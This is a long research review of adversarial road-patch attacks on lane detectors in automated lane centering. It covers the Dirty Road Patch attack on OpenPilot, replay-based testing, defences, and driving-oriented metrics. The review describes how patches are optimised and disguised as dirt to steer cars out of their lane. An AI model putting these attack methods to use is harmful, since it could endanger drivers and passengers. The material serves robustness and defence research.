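# Adversarial training and robustness benchmarking of deep lane detection models

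## Lane detectors, road patches and the ways to harden a model

Lane detection is the task of finding a road's painted lines in images from a car's forward-facing camera. Neural networks called lane detectors now do most of this work, taking a camera image and returning the positions of the lane lines. Their main use in cars on sale today is automated lane centering (ALC), which steers the car along the middle of the detected lane while the driver supervises. ALC is Level 2 driving automation, so the driver must stay ready to take over at any moment.

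Lane detectors, like other neural networks for vision, can be fooled by patterns optimised against them. An attacker can make a detector report lines where there are none, for example with a pattern printed on a road patch. Shadows, tyre marks and reflections sometimes have a similar effect without an attacker, and researchers call these environmental illusions. One attempted fix is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked images. Robustness benchmarks compare how well models perform under such conditions, with or without such fixes.

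### From camera frame to steering wheel

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe how a typical ALC system processes a camera frame. The software first crops the frame to the much smaller area of road surface that holds the lane lines. The lane detector marks points along the lines, and a curve-fitting step turns the points into smooth curves. Many detectors also use information from earlier frames, since lane lines hardly change shape between frames. The software then computes a desired driving path from the left and right curves, typically midway between them.

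A controller then calculates the steering angle that will keep the car closest to that path, commonly using PID control or model predictive control. PID control corrects the steering based on the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control simulates the next stretch of driving and picks the best steering commands for it.

The car carries out the resulting decision gradually. In the production system that Sato and colleagues studied, the steering angle can change by at most 0.25° in each 10-millisecond control step. If an attack fools the detector in only one frame and the controller demands a 90° turn, the steering angle changes by at most 1.25° before the next frame. At 45 mph (about 72 km/h), the car moves sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres in that time. A useful attack therefore has to fool the detector over consecutive frames,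 while the car drifts and the camera's view of the road shifts with it.

Some researchers train a single network to go straight from image to steering command. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, described the modular design as the industry standard at the time, chosen for accountability and safety. Modularity also makes it possible to benchmark lane detectors on their own, but a detector's errors affect passengers only through how the later steps use its output.

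### What the detectors predict

Lane lines are hard for a neural network to detect because they are long, thin and often worn away or hidden behind a lorry. Researchers have settled on about five ways of representing a lane line, and the choice determines what the network outputs.

Segmentation models classify each pixel by whether it lies on a lane line. The standard example is SCNN, which Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017) designed in *Spatial As Deep* to detect lines partly hidden by traffic. An ordinary convolutional network passes information from layer to layer. SCNN also passes it from row to row and column to column within a layer, so the visible parts of a line can help the model locate the hidden parts. SCNN outputs a probability map for each of four lane lines. The software then takes the most probable position in every twentieth row and joins these positions with a smooth curve. Segmentation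 takes a lot of computation because the model classifies every pixel, even though most are background.

*Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection* (Qin, Wang and Li, 2020) reduces computation with row-wise classification. Its model, UltraFast, locates lane lines only on preset rows of the image, each divided into cells. For each line, it picks the cell in each row that the line passes through, or an extra cell that means "no line in this row". With the usual settings for the CULane dataset, this takes about 17,000 calculations, against 1.15 million for segmentation, and a light version runs at more than 300 frames per second. Each choice uses features from the whole image, so if a car covers a line, the model can still place the line by using the other lines, the shape of the road or the direction of the traffic.

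Curve-fitting models skip the points altogether. Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020), in *PolyLaneNet*, trained a network to output the coefficients of a polynomial for each line,

$$p(y) = a_0 + a_1 y + a_2 y^2 + a_3 y^3,$$

which gives the line's horizontal position at image height $y$. Four numbers fix the shape of the whole line; the model adds a confidence score and the limits between which the line is valid. PolyLaneNet runs at 115 frames per second. OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system on which much of the attack research relies, uses the same approach on a device comparable to a smartphone. The drawback is a bias towards straight lines, because sharp curves are rare in the training data.

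The same group also built LaneATT, the best-known anchor-based model, which Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues describe in *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (2020). Its anchors are straight virtual lines, each with a fixed direction and an origin on the left, right or bottom border of the image. The method starts with 2,782 anchors and keeps the 1,000 that most often match real lane lines. For each anchor, the model predicts how likely it is to correspond to a lane line and the line's horizontal offset from the anchor at successive heights. An attention mechanism adds features from the other anchors, which helps where the paint is hidden. Several anchors usually match the same line, so a final step keeps the one with the highest confidence score and removes the near-duplicates. The paper reports 250 frames per second for LaneATT and 7.5 for SCNN.

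Keypoint models detect individual points and then group them into lines. Earlier versions linked each point to its neighbour, so one wrong link could spoil the rest of the line. *A Keypoint-based Global Association Network for Lane Detection* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced GANet, which avoids this by predicting the offset from each point to the start of its line. GANet groups points whose offsets lead to the same place, so an error in one point does not spread to the next.

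The borders between these families are a little arbitrary. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) sorts the field into four families, leaving out keypoint models. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses all five. *CLRerNet* (2023) groups anchor models with row-based ones and calls the combined group the de facto standard for detection performance.

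TuSimple, one of two datasets that recur throughout this literature, was released for a 2017 competition. It contains 6,408 labelled images of American highways, split into 3,268 for training, 358 for validation and 2,782 for testing. The images show little traffic, steady lighting and clear markings. Published accuracies on it are high and close together, at 96.53% for SCNN, 95.87% for UltraFast and 95.63% for LaneATT, so it does little to separate those three models.

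CULane is harder and about twenty times larger. Pan and colleagues recorded more than 55 hours of video from cameras on six vehicles in Beijing and extracted 133,235 frames, with 88,880 for training, 9,675 for validation and 34,680 for testing. They divided the test images into a normal category and eight difficult ones, including crowded roads, night, dazzling light and shadow. The difficult categories make up 72.3% of the test images. Annotators also marked lines that were worn away or hidden by vehicles, wherever they could infer the position from context.

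That labelling choice makes sense for driving, but it may also help attackers. A detector that learns to draw lines where no paint is visible has to rely on the rest of the image, including the road surface, where an attacker can put something. How much this helps attackers is hard to say without testing. Good scores on TuSimple and CULane do not settle the question because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, neither dataset was designed to evaluate robustness.

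### Adversarial examples and road patches

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, by optimisation, so that a model gets it wrong. Training a network means adjusting its parameters to shrink its error on given images. The attacker runs this in reverse, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the image so that the error grows. For a detector $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, an image $x$ and correct lane positions $y$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

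$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the detector's error and $S$ is the set of changes open to the attacker. In the classic form of the problem, $S$ contains only changes too faint for a person to notice. Every pixel in the picture may shift by a shade or two, and the model's answer can still be badly wrong.

An attacker would need access to the camera feed to use a change of that sort against a moving car, but a road patch requires access only to the road. The patch is a printed or painted area on the road surface, with a pattern optimised to mislead a lane detector. The Dirty Road Patch (DRP) attack of Sato and colleagues, for instance, disguises the pattern as dirt on a road repair. The set $S$ now contains changes only to the pixels that the patch covers, but these changes can be large, within the limits of what a printer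 can produce and what a driver will not find odd. The patch is also large, 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long in the main DRP trials. Drivers can see it, so it has to be disguised, whereas a pixel-level attack relies on changes too small to notice.

A single patch must work from many distances and angles as the car approaches, in different light, and after both the printer and the camera have distorted its colours. Each frame also depends on how the car steered in earlier frames. If the patch bends the detected lane to the right, the car steers right, and the next frame shows the road from further to the right. Optimising against a single photograph misses this, so a good patch comes from optimising over a whole simulated approach.

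An attack on a lane detector has to change the shape of a curve, whereas an attack on a traffic-sign classifier only has to raise or lower a probability. The controller's calculations are generally not differentiable with respect to the image, so attackers cannot optimise the steering angle directly and instead optimise a proxy, such as the slope of the desired driving path.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the full model, including its parameters, and can compute how each pixel of the patch affects the output. Sato and colleagues consider this realistic because an attacker can buy or rent the same car and reverse-engineer it, or download the code if the system is open source.

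A black-box attacker can only submit images to the model and see its outputs. In their 2021 comparison, Sato and Chen adapted the DRP attack to this setting by estimating the gradient from queries. The attacker tries many slightly different versions of the patch and infers from the outputs which changes make the attack more effective. Sato and Chen also ran a black-box search for the most damaging single painted line, varying its endpoints and width.

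An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and re-optimises the patch against the detector and the defence together. If the car compresses each image before detection, the attacker includes the compression in the optimisation and looks for a pattern that still fools the detector afterwards. Adaptive attacks are the most important test of a defence, because stopping patches made before the defence existed proves very little.

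### Hardening a detector, and what it costs

The easiest defence to add is a filter on the model's input. Compression, blurring, added noise or fewer colour levels may destroy the fine structure on which an attack pattern depends. These input transformations need no retraining, so a developer can put one in front of an existing detector. However, researchers developed most of them against faint, pixel-level changes, and they may work less well against a road patch, which is larger and more visible. A lane line is also a thin bright pattern on a grey background, so a filter strong enough to remove the attack may also remove some of the lane marking.

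In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current version of the model and trains it to find the correct lines in the attacked images. Each attack has to be generated afresh, because a pattern optimised against older parameters may no longer be the most damaging one. According to Sato and colleagues, generating an adversarial attack typically takes thousands of optimisation steps. Few developers have the computing power to do that at every training step. A common substitute is projected gradient descent, which takes a few gradient steps and clips the change to the image back into the permitted range after each one. Resistance to such small digital changes may not carry over to a road patch thirty metres long, so that needs to be tested separately.

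A developer can also train on altered images without attacking the model. Common alterations include blanking out squares, shifting colours, blending two images and pasting in pieces of others. Zhang and colleagues take images that the model handles badly, cut out regions where its attention and the true lane lines disagree, and paste them into other training images. More varied training should make the model less dependent on any single cue. Because the alterations don't come from a search for successful attacks, they will probably help more against shadows and tyre marks than against a patch designed to defeat that particular model.

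Any of these methods can easily look good if a study reports only the attack success rate, the share of attacked scenarios that meet its failure criterion. A filter that blacked out the whole image would defeat every patch, but it would also leave the car with no lane to follow. The first thing to check is therefore the loss of benign performance, meaning how much worse the detector or the car does when nobody is attacking it. Sato and Chen noted in 2021 that robustness and ordinary performance typically trade off. Because nearly all driving happens without a patch on the road, even a small loss there could outweigh a large gain against a rare attack. Another problem shows up only if somebody re-optimises the patch against the finished defence. If the new patch works, the developer has given up accuracy or computing time for a defence that a competent attacker can bypass.

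### What each kind of test can show

The easiest way to test a lane detector is to run it on labelled photographs, with or without a patch pasted in, and count how many lane points or lines it detects correctly. Researchers can quickly compare results across thousands of images this way, but the results are only weak evidence of how a car would drive. For example, Sato and Chen noted in 2022 that a car can stay centred between detected lines that are well off their true positions, as long as they run parallel to the real ones. The usual scores also count all mistakes equally, though a mistake about the line immediately beside the car matters far more than the same mistake one lane over.

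Replayed footage adds the car's motion. Sato and colleagues take a recorded drive, use equations of vehicle motion to compute where each steering command would have put the car, and then shift and rotate the next recorded frame to match. The detector's output thus affects the images that follow, so this is a limited form of closed loop. The footage shows a real road, but the patch is digital. The method can show a car leaving its lane but not what it would hit, and it works only near the recorded path. In one example, a sideways shift of 1 metre with a 10° rotation left gaps at the edges of the frame, although the cropped area that the detector uses stayed complete.

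Researchers study collisions in closed-loop rendered simulations, where they can place a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck beside the lane and repeat the same approach as often as they like. They can also add a shadow or a tyre mark to an otherwise identical scene and measure its effect alone. However, a detector may behave differently on rendered roads than on real ones. Zhang and colleagues measured part of this gap with LaneATT. After training on their rendered images, the model had an F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented lines, of 69.32% on the CULane test set, against 76.68% after training on CULane itself. They call the gap acceptable, and it may well be for ranking models, but it is as large as many of the differences that robustness studies report.

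The term "physical test" covers very different experiments. Sato and colleagues printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's dashcam at them from a tripod. This tested the effects of the printing, the light and the lens, but nothing moved. They then drove a real Toyota with no patch on the road and injected a prepared attack into the software at the point where the lane detector delivers its output. Neither experiment tested whether a printed patch could make a moving car swerve. The researchers said that a full test would have been dangerous because OpenPilot would not engage on their car below 28 mph (45 km/h), and that they had no access to a private track where they could lay a patch.

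## Replayed driving footage: the patch attack that defences must stop

Sato and colleagues had no track on which to lay a full-size patch, so they drew most of their evidence for the DRP attack from recorded drives. Recordings also suit the attack because designing a patch takes thousands of optimisation steps, and each step requires an estimate of what the camera would see if the car drove over the latest version. Driving a real car down the same road thousands of times is impractical, and a full driving simulator would need a detailed 3D model of that road and would be very slow to launch at every step. A replay needs only one recording of an ordinary drive.

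### Turning a recording into a test

A recorded frame shows the road from where the car was, but the test requires the view from where the car would have been if it had reacted to the patch. The replay software therefore first projects each frame to a bird's-eye view. In this view a metre of road covers the same number of pixels everywhere, so the software can paste the patch onto one spot on the road and keep it there from frame to frame. It then converts the image back to the driver's perspective, crops it and passes it to the lane detector. OpenPilot's own controller turns the detected lines into a steering angle.

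A motion model predicts where that steering angle would take the car before the next frame. Sato and colleagues use the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. In its simplest form, a car with wheelbase $L$ and speed $v$, whose front wheel points at an angle $\phi$, changes its heading $\psi$ and its sideways position $y$ at the rates

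$$\dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\phi, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\psi.$$

The software compares the predicted position and heading with the recorded ones, then shifts and rotates the next bird's-eye image by the difference. The detector receives the shifted image, the controller steers again, and the cycle repeats until the clip ends. The simulated car keeps to the speed limit, so the patch can affect only its steering.

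Other groups have built similar tools, including one described in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) for a network that steers directly from camera images. It creates each new view by transforming the nearest recorded frame. NVIDIA's engineers valued this method because it uses real camera images and can recreate the exact circumstances of a failure on the road. Sato and Chen reused the DRP replay for their 2022 comparison of four detectors because they judged full simulators too demanding for a large study.

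### Why one fooled frame does nothing

Under OpenPilot's steering limit, fooling the lane detector on one frame moves a car at 72 km/h only about 0.3 millimetres sideways before the next frame arrives 50 milliseconds later. If the detector finds the lane correctly in the next frame, the controller steers back without the passengers noticing.

If the detector stays fooled and the steering angle grows at its maximum rate, the car's heading changes roughly with the square of the elapsed time and its sideways drift grows roughly with the cube. Ten bad frames in a row therefore cause hundreds of times as much drift as one. A rough calculation from the 0.3-millimetre figure suggests that a car at 72 km/h would have to be misdirected continuously for between half and three-quarters of a second to drift 30 centimetres.

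The patch therefore has to shift the detected lane in the same direction for a dozen or more successive frames. A pattern that works very well from the centre of the lane is of little use if it stops working once the car has drifted 10 centimetres.

### Bending the detected lane

Since an attacker cannot optimise the steering angle directly, Sato and colleagues instead bend the desired driving path, which the controller is built to follow. Let $\rho_t(d)$ be the path's sideways position at distance $d$ ahead of the car in frame $t$. The main part of their lane-bending objective is the sum of the path's slopes over all distances and all frames,

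$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{d}\frac{\partial \rho_t(d)}{\partial d}.$$

The path bends left or right depending on whether $F$ is increased or decreased. Because the sum runs over the whole clip, a pattern that works very well in one frame but fails in the rest has little effect on the total.

The objective also has to be differentiable with respect to the patch. The detector outputs points along each lane line, and the attack fits a polynomial to them by least squares. This fit and the average of the left and right curves both have exact formulas, so the optimiser can calculate how a change at any detected point would bend the path. The attack uses an approximate gradient, averaged over the frames, for the conversion between the driver's view and the bird's-eye view.

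Lane bending only approximates the effect on steering. OpenPilot, for example, follows a blend of the midpoint between the two lane lines and a path that the network predicts directly, weighted by the network's confidence in each. The controller may also smooth out a severe bend. These differences matter less because the lane-bending objective only guides the search for a patch. The replay scores the finished patch by running OpenPilot's real controller and measuring where the car goes.

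The researchers also restrict the pattern to resemble dirt. It can only lighten an asphalt-coloured background in shades of grey, and it must stay darker than the painted lane lines. In the main trials only half of the patch's pixels may change. A penalty in the objective, with an adjustable weight, keeps the changes faint. Where the patch would cover a real lane line, the line appears unaltered on top of it, so it remains visible to the detector. The researchers say the attack would be easier without this last rule.

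During optimisation, the software blurs the patch to imitate a slightly out-of-focus camera and adds random errors to the car's predicted position and heading. Both steps make the car harder to defend, because the patch already withstands some of the smoothing that a defensive filter would apply, and small deviations from the expected approach will not stop the attack.

### Results on OpenPilot

The main target was the lane detector in OpenPilot v0.7.0, released in December 2019. The footage came from the comma2k19 dataset, which Schäfer, Santana and colleagues (2018) present in *A Commute in Data*. The dataset holds more than 33 hours of commuting between San Jose and San Francisco, split into 2,019 one-minute segments, with the car's own data and precise position estimates alongside the video. Sato and colleagues picked 40 ten-second clips with clear road ahead, half on highways and half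 on local roads. They attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right, generating a separate patch for each of the 80 scenarios.

An attack succeeds if, within 2.5 seconds, the car strays at least 0.735 metres on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, from the path it would have taken in the same clip without the patch. Each distance is half the difference between the width of the lane (3.6 metres on a highway, 2.7 on a local road) and the width of a Toyota RAV4 with its mirrors (about 2.13 metres). A car that starts in the middle of the lane and strays this far has just reached the line, and whether it hits anything depends on what is there.

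That distance is small on local roads. In the later replays by Sato and Chen, four other detectors let the car drift about 0.2 metres from the lane centre even without an attack. Measuring from the unattacked path, as the DRP trials do, should exclude most of this drift from the score.

The time limit is an estimate of how long a driver needs to react. California's handbook for commercial drivers allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act on it, a total of at least 2.5 seconds. British guidance uses 3 seconds, but the researchers chose 2.5 to avoid overstating the attack's success. These times are for braking, but the researchers argue that someone who has handed over the steering is about as ready to steer as an ordinary driver is to brake, and that real reactions are probably slower. They cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash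 that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working.

With the heaviest penalty on visible changes, 78 of 80 attacks (97.5%) succeeded, in an average of 0.903 seconds. With the two lighter penalties, all 80 succeeded, in averages of 0.887 and 0.886 seconds. The average change in pixel brightness ranged from about 2% of the full scale for the faintest patches to 7% for the most visible, so the attacker gains almost nothing by making the pattern bolder. The steering limit is a likely reason. If the car needs well over half a second to drift that far under the worst possible steering, attacks that average 0.9 seconds could not be much faster.

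Sato and colleagues designed and scored each patch on the same clip with the same motion model, and the optimiser stops once the simulated drift is large enough. A 100% success rate therefore means roughly that the search found a working pattern every time it tried. The success rates show that patterns that fool the detector exist for nearly every stretch of road in the sample, but they are weaker evidence of how well one patch would work against a car that approaches it slightly differently.

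Two further trials address that question using the same patches. In one, the researchers added random errors to the car's position at every 10-millisecond control step. With errors of up to 1.2 centimetres, which is near the known inaccuracy of the bicycle model, 97.5% of attacks still succeeded. With errors of up to 9.6 centimetres, 95% succeeded, but this is weaker evidence because the noise itself may have helped push the car off course. Errors of that size, left uncorrected, would typically add up to about half a metre within a second.

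In the other trial, the car started from 27 positions across the lane and at slightly different distances from the patch. The attack succeeded 98 to 100% of the time from the centre of the lane and 88% of the time when the car started almost on the right-hand line. A patch made for one approach path evidently still works for a fair range of others.

A near-perfect attack is useful for testing defences, such as the input filters that Sato and colleagues later tried. If almost every patch works on the unprotected system, any fall in the success rate after a defence is added must come from the defence.

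### How much weaker are simpler attacks?

Sato and colleagues compared the DRP attack with two simpler ones. The first optimises a patch for a single frame, using the same lane-bending objective. It averages over random shifts and rotations of the patch, a standard technique called expectation over transformation, instead of simulating the drive. The researchers optimised a patch for each of the first few frames and kept the best.

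The second is a solid white line, 10 centimetres wide, drawn across the same area of road. It builds on earlier work at Tencent, where researchers used white stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane on a road without markings, but here the real markings were present. The DRP researchers tried every combination of start and end points at 20-centimetre intervals and again kept the most successful line. They allowed this line, unlike the DRP pattern, to be as white as real lane paint.

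| Length of patch area | DRP attack | Single-frame patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

The comparison with the single-frame patch is the more informative of the two. Both attacks use the same objective to bend the lane, so most of the gap must come from simulating how the car moves. Random shifts and rotations cover many views that the car will never have, while the replay concentrates on the sequence of views that the patch causes.

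Patch length affects all three attacks, again partly because of the steering limit. In these trials the patch begins 7 metres in front of the car, so a 12-metre patch ends 19 metres ahead. At 65 mph (105 km/h) the car covers that distance in about two-thirds of a second, less than the average time a full-length DRP attack needs. A short patch therefore has to turn the car early, and far enough off course that the car drifts the rest of the way.

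The table also shows that, at 24 metres, a single-frame patch fails in nearly four out of five scenarios with no defence in place. A developer who tested a filter or a training method against that attack alone could easily credit the defence with protection that the car's slow steering already provided.

### What replay leaves out

The shifted images are only approximately right. A bird's-eye projection treats everything in the frame as flat on the road, so anything that rises above the surface, such as a barrier or another car, gets smeared when the view moves. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at comma.ai, the company behind OpenPilot, list the faults of a more elaborate version that estimates the depth of each point in the scene. Errors in the depth estimates distort the image, hidden areas have to be filled in, and reflections and headlights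 look wrong at night. The faults grow with distance from the recorded position, so the team typically keeps the simulated car within 4 metres of it.

In the DRP trials, the car's sideways movement stays well inside that range, since an attack succeeds after less than a metre, and the detector sees only the central strip of road, where distortion is mildest. It may matter more that an optimiser designing patches on shifted images could come to rely on quirks that no real camera would produce. Goff and colleagues found a similar effect in driving models trained on shifted images, which learned to exploit the distortions because these reveal how far the car has strayed. Adding errors to the car's motion does not rule out such reliance in the patch optimiser, because the images are still made the same way. The simulator runs and the printed miniature are better checks because they used other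 sources of images.

The other cars in a recording cannot respond either, even if the simulated car swerves towards them. The DRP clips avoid this problem by using clear roads. Newer methods rebuild the recorded drive as a 3D scene. *Cam2Sim* (2026) does this for the CARLA driving simulator and lets a driving model steer through the rebuilt scene, though so far it supports only a model that predicts steering directly from images. *Dash2Sim* (2026) starts from ordinary dashcam videos and has recovered 724.5 kilometres of driving in 17 American cities. According to the paper, closed-loop planning tests also need a map and a model of how other road users react, and a plain recording provides neither.

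The replay uses a 2.5-second limit in place of a driver. To partly fill this gap, Sato and colleagues surveyed 100 people with driving experience online, showing them still frames from one local-road clip and asking whether they would take over from the lane-centering system. For the two fainter kinds of patch, fewer than 15% said they would take over 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded, about the same as for a plain patch with no pattern. However, the survey measured suspicion beforehand, and people looking at still frames cannot feel a car start to pull to one side. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) includes driver intervention in its tests of OpenPilot. Highly alert drivers prevented more accidents, but attacks on the steering remained hard to counter.

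OpenPilot has also changed since the attack was tested. Version 0.7.0 steered partly by the lane lines it detected. In the version that Goff and colleagues describe, the network still predicts lane lines, but only for display, so bending them would no longer turn the wheel directly. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) reports that strips of light on a miniature road misled OpenPilot v0.9.5, so newer versions are not safe from misleading marks. However, the 97.5 to 100% success rates were measured on the 2019 design, and attacking a newer version would require patches optimised against its own driving path.

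## Scoring robustness: image accuracy against lateral deviation

A replay produces a path for the car, and the distance between that path and the lane centre is a natural score for a lane detector. Most published results instead score models by counting correct points in single images. The two scores can rank the same models differently under attack, so whether a defence appears to work can depend on which one is used.

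### Counting correct points and lines

The standard image scores come from the 2017 TuSimple competition. The labels give each lane line's horizontal position at a set $H$ of fixed rows in the image. A predicted point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true point in the same row, and accuracy is the share of rows with a correct point:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|\hat{x}_i - x_i| < 20\,\big],$$

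where $\hat{x}_i$ is the predicted position in row $i$ and $x_i$ the true one.

The F1 score is computed over whole lines, and a line counts as found if its accuracy is at least 0.85. Precision $P$ is the share of detected lines that match a true line, recall $R$ is the share of true lines that the model found, and F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. CULane's version draws each line as a band 30 pixels wide and measures how much the predicted and true bands overlap. Sato and Chen consider this measure almost equivalent to accuracy.

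They also point out that nobody has justified the 20-pixel and 0.85 thresholds. The 20-pixel limit represents very different distances along the road. When Sato and Chen cropped other footage to match TuSimple's view, they made the lane fill 78% of the image width, or about 1,000 of 1,280 pixels. If that lane is 3.6 metres wide, 20 pixels is about 7 centimetres at the bottom of the image. Further up, where perspective narrows the lane to 100 pixels, 20 pixels is about 72 centimetres.

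Tabelini and colleagues showed that the accuracy metric's leniency at a distance can hide large differences in fit. They fitted polynomials directly to the true lines in the TuSimple test set to find the best score each type of curve could reach. Straight lines reached 96.22%, so a model that drew every bend as a well-placed straight line would beat the published accuracy of both UltraFast and LaneATT. Fifth-degree curves raised the accuracy only to 98.03%. Lane Position Deviation, an older measure that averages the error on the two lines beside the car, fell from 1.512 for straight lines to 0.382 for fifth-degree curves.

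### A worked example

Suppose a detector places the left line 25 pixels too far left in every row and the right line 25 pixels too far right. Every point exceeds the 20-pixel limit, so accuracy and F1 are zero. But the two errors cancel when the software takes the midpoint of the lines, so the desired path is correct and the car drives normally.

If both lines move 25 pixels to the left instead, accuracy is still zero, but the error is dangerous rather than harmless. A fixed number of pixels covers more road at greater distances, so the lane appears to swing left and the car steers left to follow it. If both lines were shifted sideways by a fixed number of centimetres, they would stay parallel to the real ones on the road, and their error in pixels would shrink with distance.

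The opposite failure is also possible. Take a line with labels in 48 rows, and suppose the detector gets only the five rows nearest the car wrong. Its accuracy is 43/48, or 0.896, so the line counts as found. The score is the same whether those five points are 21 pixels off or 200. If they bend the fitted path enough to leave the car pointing 1.5° away from the lane, at 29 metres per second (about 65 mph) it drifts

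$$29 \times \sin(1.5°) \times 1 \approx 0.76 \text{ metres}$$

in one second. That exceeds the 0.735 metres that counts as a successful attack on a highway in the DRP trials. One bad frame would not do this, because of the steering limit, but a road patch can cause the same error in frame after frame.

Mixing up lines can be even worse. If the detector misses the line to the car's left but finds the next one over, the software may treat that line as the edge of the car's own lane. With lanes 3.6 metres wide, the midpoint of the perceived lane then moves 1.8 metres to the left. Image accuracy falls no further than it would if the detector had missed the outer line instead.

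### Measuring the deviation instead

Sato and Chen proposed two scores that take the steering into account. End-to-End Lateral Deviation (E2E-LD) is the largest distance between the car and the lane centre while the detector's output steers the car:

$$\text{E2E-LD} = \max_{t \le T_E} |L_t - C_t|,$$

where $L_t$ is the car's sideways position at time $t$, $C_t$ is that of the lane centre, and $T_E$ is the length of the test. They set $T_E$ to 20 frames, or one second, because DRP attacks take about that long to succeed. E2E-LD values are comparable only for the same $T_E$, since a car that is drifting away will be further off after two seconds than after one.

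Sato and Chen judged the frame-by-frame replay used to compute E2E-LD too slow to repeat throughout a model's training. Their faster substitute, Per-frame Simulated Lateral Deviation (PSLD), needs one image and the true position of the lane centre.

To calculate it, the software runs the detector on the image, lets the controller choose a steering angle and moves the simulated car forward by one frame. From then on it ignores the detector and steers by the true lane centre, so it needs no further images. It records the car's largest distance from the centre over $T_p$ frames and divides by $T_p$:

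$$\text{PSLD} = \frac{1}{T_p}\max_{1 \le t \le T_p} |\tilde{L}_t - C_t|,$$

where $\tilde{L}_t$ is the car's simulated position. PSLD therefore estimates how much harm a single detection does before correct steering can undo it. A larger $T_p$ captures more of the after-effects but also lets errors in the simulation build up. Sato and Chen report results for $T_p = 10$, or half a second.

The lane centre in these tests comes from human driving. For PSLD, the researchers fed the human driver's path to the simulated controller and used the resulting smoother path as the centre. They consider this good enough to show general trends but not subtle differences between models.

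### Do image scores predict driving?

Sato and Chen needed footage with both lane labels and driving data to compare the scores. They knew of no such dataset, so they built Comma2k19-LD by hand-labelling the left and right lane lines in 100 one-second clips (2,000 frames) from comma2k19. They chose the clips at random from stretches driven at more than 30 mph (48 km/h).

The four models tested were SCNN, UltraFast, PolyLaneNet and LaneATT, all trained on TuSimple. Each model was run on every clip with and without an adversarial patch 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long. Half of the patches pushed the car left and half pushed it right. OpenPilot's model predictive controller steered the car, and the speed came from the human driver in the recording.

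The four models produce different kinds of output, so the researchers needed an attack objective that worked for all of them. They averaged the positions of the predicted lines, weighted by the model's confidence in each, and optimised the patch to move that average sideways.

They then used Pearson's correlation coefficient $r$ to measure how closely each score tracked E2E-LD across the 100 clips. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

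| Correlation with E2E-LD | SCNN | UltraFast | PolyLaneNet | LaneATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.57 |
| F1, no attack | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.58 |
| PSLD, no attack | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy, attack | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.27 | 0.08 |
| F1, attack | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| PSLD, attack | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Without an attack, all the correlations are statistically significant. Under attack, all the PSLD correlations remain significant, but only three of the eight image-score correlations do: accuracy for UltraFast and both scores for PolyLaneNet.

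### What the minus signs mean

E2E-LD is a distance in metres, and a larger distance is worse, so the correlations of −0.55 or stronger mean that the car tends to stay closer to the lane centre in clips where the detector is more accurate. Without an attack, the scores agree moderately well. Sato and Chen instead read these correlations as a conflict between image scores and driving, and conclude that recent gains in accuracy may not have improved driving and may even have made it worse.

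Another result in the same study supports this reading. Sato and Chen also measured the average distance between detected and true lines in a bird's-eye view. Like E2E-LD, that distance is an error, and the two correlated positively for every model, as one would expect if E2E-LD had entered the calculation as a plain distance. The mix-up may have started with the wording, since they describe UltraFast's 0.18 metres as the highest E2E-LD of the four models, although it is the smallest deviation.

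PSLD looks less useful in normal driving when the sign of the correlation is interpreted correctly. Accuracy correlates more strongly with E2E-LD than PSLD does for UltraFast, PolyLaneNet and LaneATT, and PSLD is clearly ahead only for SCNN. For LaneATT, the correlation of 0.38 between PSLD and E2E-LD means that PSLD accounts for about 14% of the variation in E2E-LD.

The same confusion affected a search for better thresholds. Sato and Chen varied the pixel limit from 5 to 50 and the line threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 to find where F1 had the highest correlation with E2E-LD. A useful F1 score would fall as E2E-LD rises, so the highest correlation marks the weakest agreement. For normal driving, the search selected 5 pixels and 0.9, where hardly any line counted as found and F1 lay between 0.01 and 0.10. This search could not have found thresholds that improve the agreement, so it can't support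 the paper's conclusion that adjusting them doesn't help.

The study better supports a narrower claim, that image scores are unreliable for choosing between models. The correlations compare clips for one model at a time. Across the four models, average accuracy without an attack ranged from 0.78 to 0.93, while average deviation stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 metres. PolyLaneNet had the lowest accuracy by a wide margin but stayed in lane about as well as the others. Four models are too few for statistics, but ruling out PolyLaneNet because of its accuracy would not have improved lane-keeping.

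### Under attack

The relationship between image scores and driving performance mostly disappears when there is a patch on the road. One likely reason is that accuracy treats all misses beyond 20 pixels the same. Two patches may both push most of the line past that limit and so produce similar accuracy, even though one bends the line twice as far.

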